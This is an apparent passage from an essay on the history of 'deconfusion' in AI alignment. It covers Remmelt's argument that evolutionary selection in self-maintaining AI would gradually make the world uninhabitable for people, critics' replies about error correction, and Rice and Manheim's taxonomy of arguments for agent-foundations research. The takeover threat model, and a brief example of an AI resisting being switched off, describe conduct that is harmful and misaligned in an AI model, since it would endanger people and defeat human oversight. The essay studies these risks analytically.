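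Remmelt's argument starts from the fact that hardware wears out. An autonomous AI would have to keep producing new parts, and both the parts and the code stored in them would vary. Variants that were better at getting themselves maintained and copied would become more common. Remmelt thought this would happen even to an AI that looked like a single agent, because it would still be a population of connected parts. Most conditions that suit such parts would be deadly to people, so the system would gradually make the world uninhabitable for them.

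Many alignment researchers think of evolution as too slow to matter here. Remmelt quoted a calculation by Yudkowsky from 2007 about a gene whose bearers have 3% more children than others. In a population of 100,000, the average number of generations it needs to spread to everyone is

2 × ln(100,000) / 0.03 ≈ 768.

At 25 years per generation, that is about 19,000 years. Remmelt replied that the calculation does not apply to AI. Machines can copy code to each other in milliseconds, without waiting for a new generation. An AI also writes new code deliberately rather than relying on random mutations. A variant's advantage also varies. For example, one copy of the sickle cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, and the protection is of little use where there is no malaria.

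Several readers thought he had underestimated error correction. An AI could store three copies of its core program and follow the majority wherever they differ. If each copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place, at least two would be wrong there only about 3 times in a million. More copies would make this rarer. One reader suggested that an AI could protect an unchanging core this way and let only the tools it controls adapt.

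Remmelt replied that this works for a fixed program, because the system can compare it with a stored original. In his view, a system that keeps learning has no such original, and nobody can list in advance all the changes that would count as errors. To keep up, a controller would have to learn too, and would then need its own controller. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI can learn about the world while keeping its goals fixed. His definitions don't answer this, though they exclude a system that stops learning altogether.

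The speed of the process is just as important. One reader called the post the clearest and most persuasive statement of Remmelt's position so far, but expected selection to be so weak, and the AI so good at correcting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes. Remmelt had written that extinction would take at most hundreds of years. He gave reasons to expect fast evolution but said he couldn't calculate the actual rate. Without a rate, readers can't tell from his argument whether people have centuries or billions of years.

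Another reader argued that people already make an enormous number of perfect copies of software every day, so there is little variation for evolution to work on. Remmelt replied that the comment did not address the essay's ideas. The reader answered that Remmelt misunderstood evolution, and the conversation soon ended. Each thought the other was confused, and they could not use the term "deconfusion" to determine who was right.

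### A branch on maps of the field

People who surveyed alignment research also began to treat deconfusion as a category. In July 2020, the LessWrong user philip_b sorted existing work into three groups while choosing a research area: research to deconfuse people about AI, "good enough" alignment for systems short of superintelligence, and direct work on problems that apply to both. He put MIRI's agent foundations in the first group, along with AIXI and Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal that advanced AI may arrive as many specialised services rather than one general agent.

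philip_b thought deconfusion was the most useful of his three groups of work. He argued that a superintelligent AI would have to be aligned perfectly, and that this problem was too confusing to solve without first understanding it better. One commenter replied that the classification seemed to follow from this conclusion, since the second group contained only work that philip_b considered hacky. The same commenter added that deconfusion is also an attempt to solve alignment, so it isn't separate from the third group. Another pointed out that philip_b had argued only about importance and neglected how easy it is to make progress on each kind of work. This commenter added that some of the things people are confused about may be irrelevant to safety.

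Late in 2020, another writer published a map of the field based on a diagram by Paul Christiano and added a branch for deconfusion. The branch included agent foundations, Drexler's work on AI services, Shimi's work on goal-directedness and the theory of mesa-optimizers. The writer said that the map itself was partly an attempt at deconfusion.

In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Neel Nanda listed deconfusion as one of five approaches to AI alignment. The others were addressing specific stories of how AI could cause a catastrophe, planning how to build a safe AI, doing work that helps in many possible futures, and building up the field. He wrote the document while trying to find his way into alignment research, and later marked it as extremely out of date.

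At first, deconfusion research seemed strange and ridiculously ambitious to him, and he could not see how researchers could direct it well or tell whether their work was useful. Examples of success changed his mind. In mathematics, he named probability theory, which gives people a precise way to reason about uncertainty, and game theory, which does the same for conflict and strategy. In alignment, he included embedded agency and mesa-optimizers, but also Drexler's AI services, Christiano's definition of alignment as an AI trying to do what its operator wants, and Richard Ngo's restatement of the case for AI risk.

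Since he chose these examples after the fact, they don't answer his original question about feedback. He also thought deconfusion looks better if powerful AI is a long way off, because deconfusion work may take many years to produce results.

Nanda's category is much wider than MIRI's programme. It includes Drexler, who argued against the picture of AI as a single maximizing agent that MIRI's researchers had spent years studying. Nanda even counted thinking up the motivations for each of his five approaches as good deconfusion. If so, the category contains part of each of the others and no longer identifies a separate group of researchers.

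### Which argument is the argument from deconfusion?

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, tried to sort out why anyone should do MIRI's kind of research. "Highly reliable agent designs" was MIRI's name for much of what this history calls agent foundations. Issa Rice and David Manheim found that supporters and critics often had different arguments in mind, and they separated four:

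- **Incidental utility.** The research improves understanding of some topics relevant to safety. Wei Dai, for instance, thought decision theory could help people recognise how an AI system's flawed decision procedure might fail.
- **Deconfusion.** Becoming less confused about agency will help people align AI, and without this there is no hope of aligning it.
- **Precise specification.** Researchers can find a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up.
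- **Prediction.** Researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

Only the argument from incidental utility is modest. The other three support the claims that this is the most important kind of safety research and that people cannot align a smarter-than-human AI without it.

According to Rice and Manheim, the argument from deconfusion begins with historical successes like the ones Soares described. Supporters expect similar progress on minds, agency and counterfactuals, and think researchers can speed it up by working on the confusion directly. Clearer understanding would then help people predict, detect and fix safety problems, and satisfy themselves that a system is doing what they want. On this view, trying to align AI without that understanding would be like trying to reach the moon without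 calculus or Newton's physics.

Researchers may only need to become much less confused than they are now. The argument does not require them to arrive at any theory. Demski said in 2018 that he did not believe there was one true rationality or decision theory to be found. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused after accepting this, and because safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while he was confused.

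Precise specification and prediction are more ambitious versions of the same argument. Rice and Manheim explained the difference between them with a little logic. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and satisfactorily predict how the AI system x will act. Then

precise specification: P(x) is true for at least one advanced AI system x;

prediction: P(x) is true for every AI system x.

To build an agent from the ground up, researchers have to understand one system that they designed for the purpose, while prediction requires them to deal with whatever systems other people build. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Wentworth was aiming at prediction, in the way that physicists use statistical mechanics to predict the behaviour of a gas without calculating the motion of every particle. Rice and Manheim knew of no MIRI researcher who had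 argued for prediction, though some critics seemed to think MIRI was promising it. Separating the arguments was useful because it showed that some of these critics were attacking a claim MIRI had not made.

They also put the whole case into one logical expression. It says that the research is promising if

AI safety matters, and safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of A, B or C is true,

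where

- A is that even an imprecise theory of rationality helps people align AI (deconfusion);
- B is that people can find a precise theory and can use it to help align AI (precise specification);
- C is that people can find a theory that predicts any agent (prediction).

The expression shows that the argument from deconfusion assumes the least about the theory but the most about its usefulness, since even a vague theory has to help. But the expression has a gap, because B includes the condition that people can use the theory and C does not, even though Rice and Manheim record the objection that a theory of this kind might not help either.

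Rice and Manheim list two objections specifically to deconfusion. One, which they take from Rohin Shah, is that there are too many steps between a vague theory and a safe system. They call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory on it, as economists hope to do when they start from individual preferences, derive how markets work, and then explain inflation. An imprecise theory supports at most one further level. If each step is right 80% of the time, a conclusion three steps from the theory is right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Shah expected MIRI's theories always to be imprecise.

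Supporters could answer that people often benefit from clearer ideas without building anything on them. Someone who understands that an AI may resist being switched off will look for this in tests, even if she has no theory of agency. That answer is reasonable, but it supports only the argument's claim that deconfusion helps, not its claim that alignment is hopeless without it.

The other objection, from Ngo, is that agent foundations is not the only way to become less confused. People who study machine learning systems also clarify concepts, and cognitive psychologists might too. This objection is much harder for MIRI's supporters to answer if they accept a list of successes like Nanda's, because many of his examples came from outside agent foundations. If "deconfusion" covers all conceptual work, people very plausibly need some of it before they can align a superintelligent AI, but that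 is no reason to choose decision theory or logical uncertainty over experiments on language models. To defend that choice, MIRI's supporters need the narrow sense of the word, and it is far less obvious that alignment depends on deconfusion in that sense.
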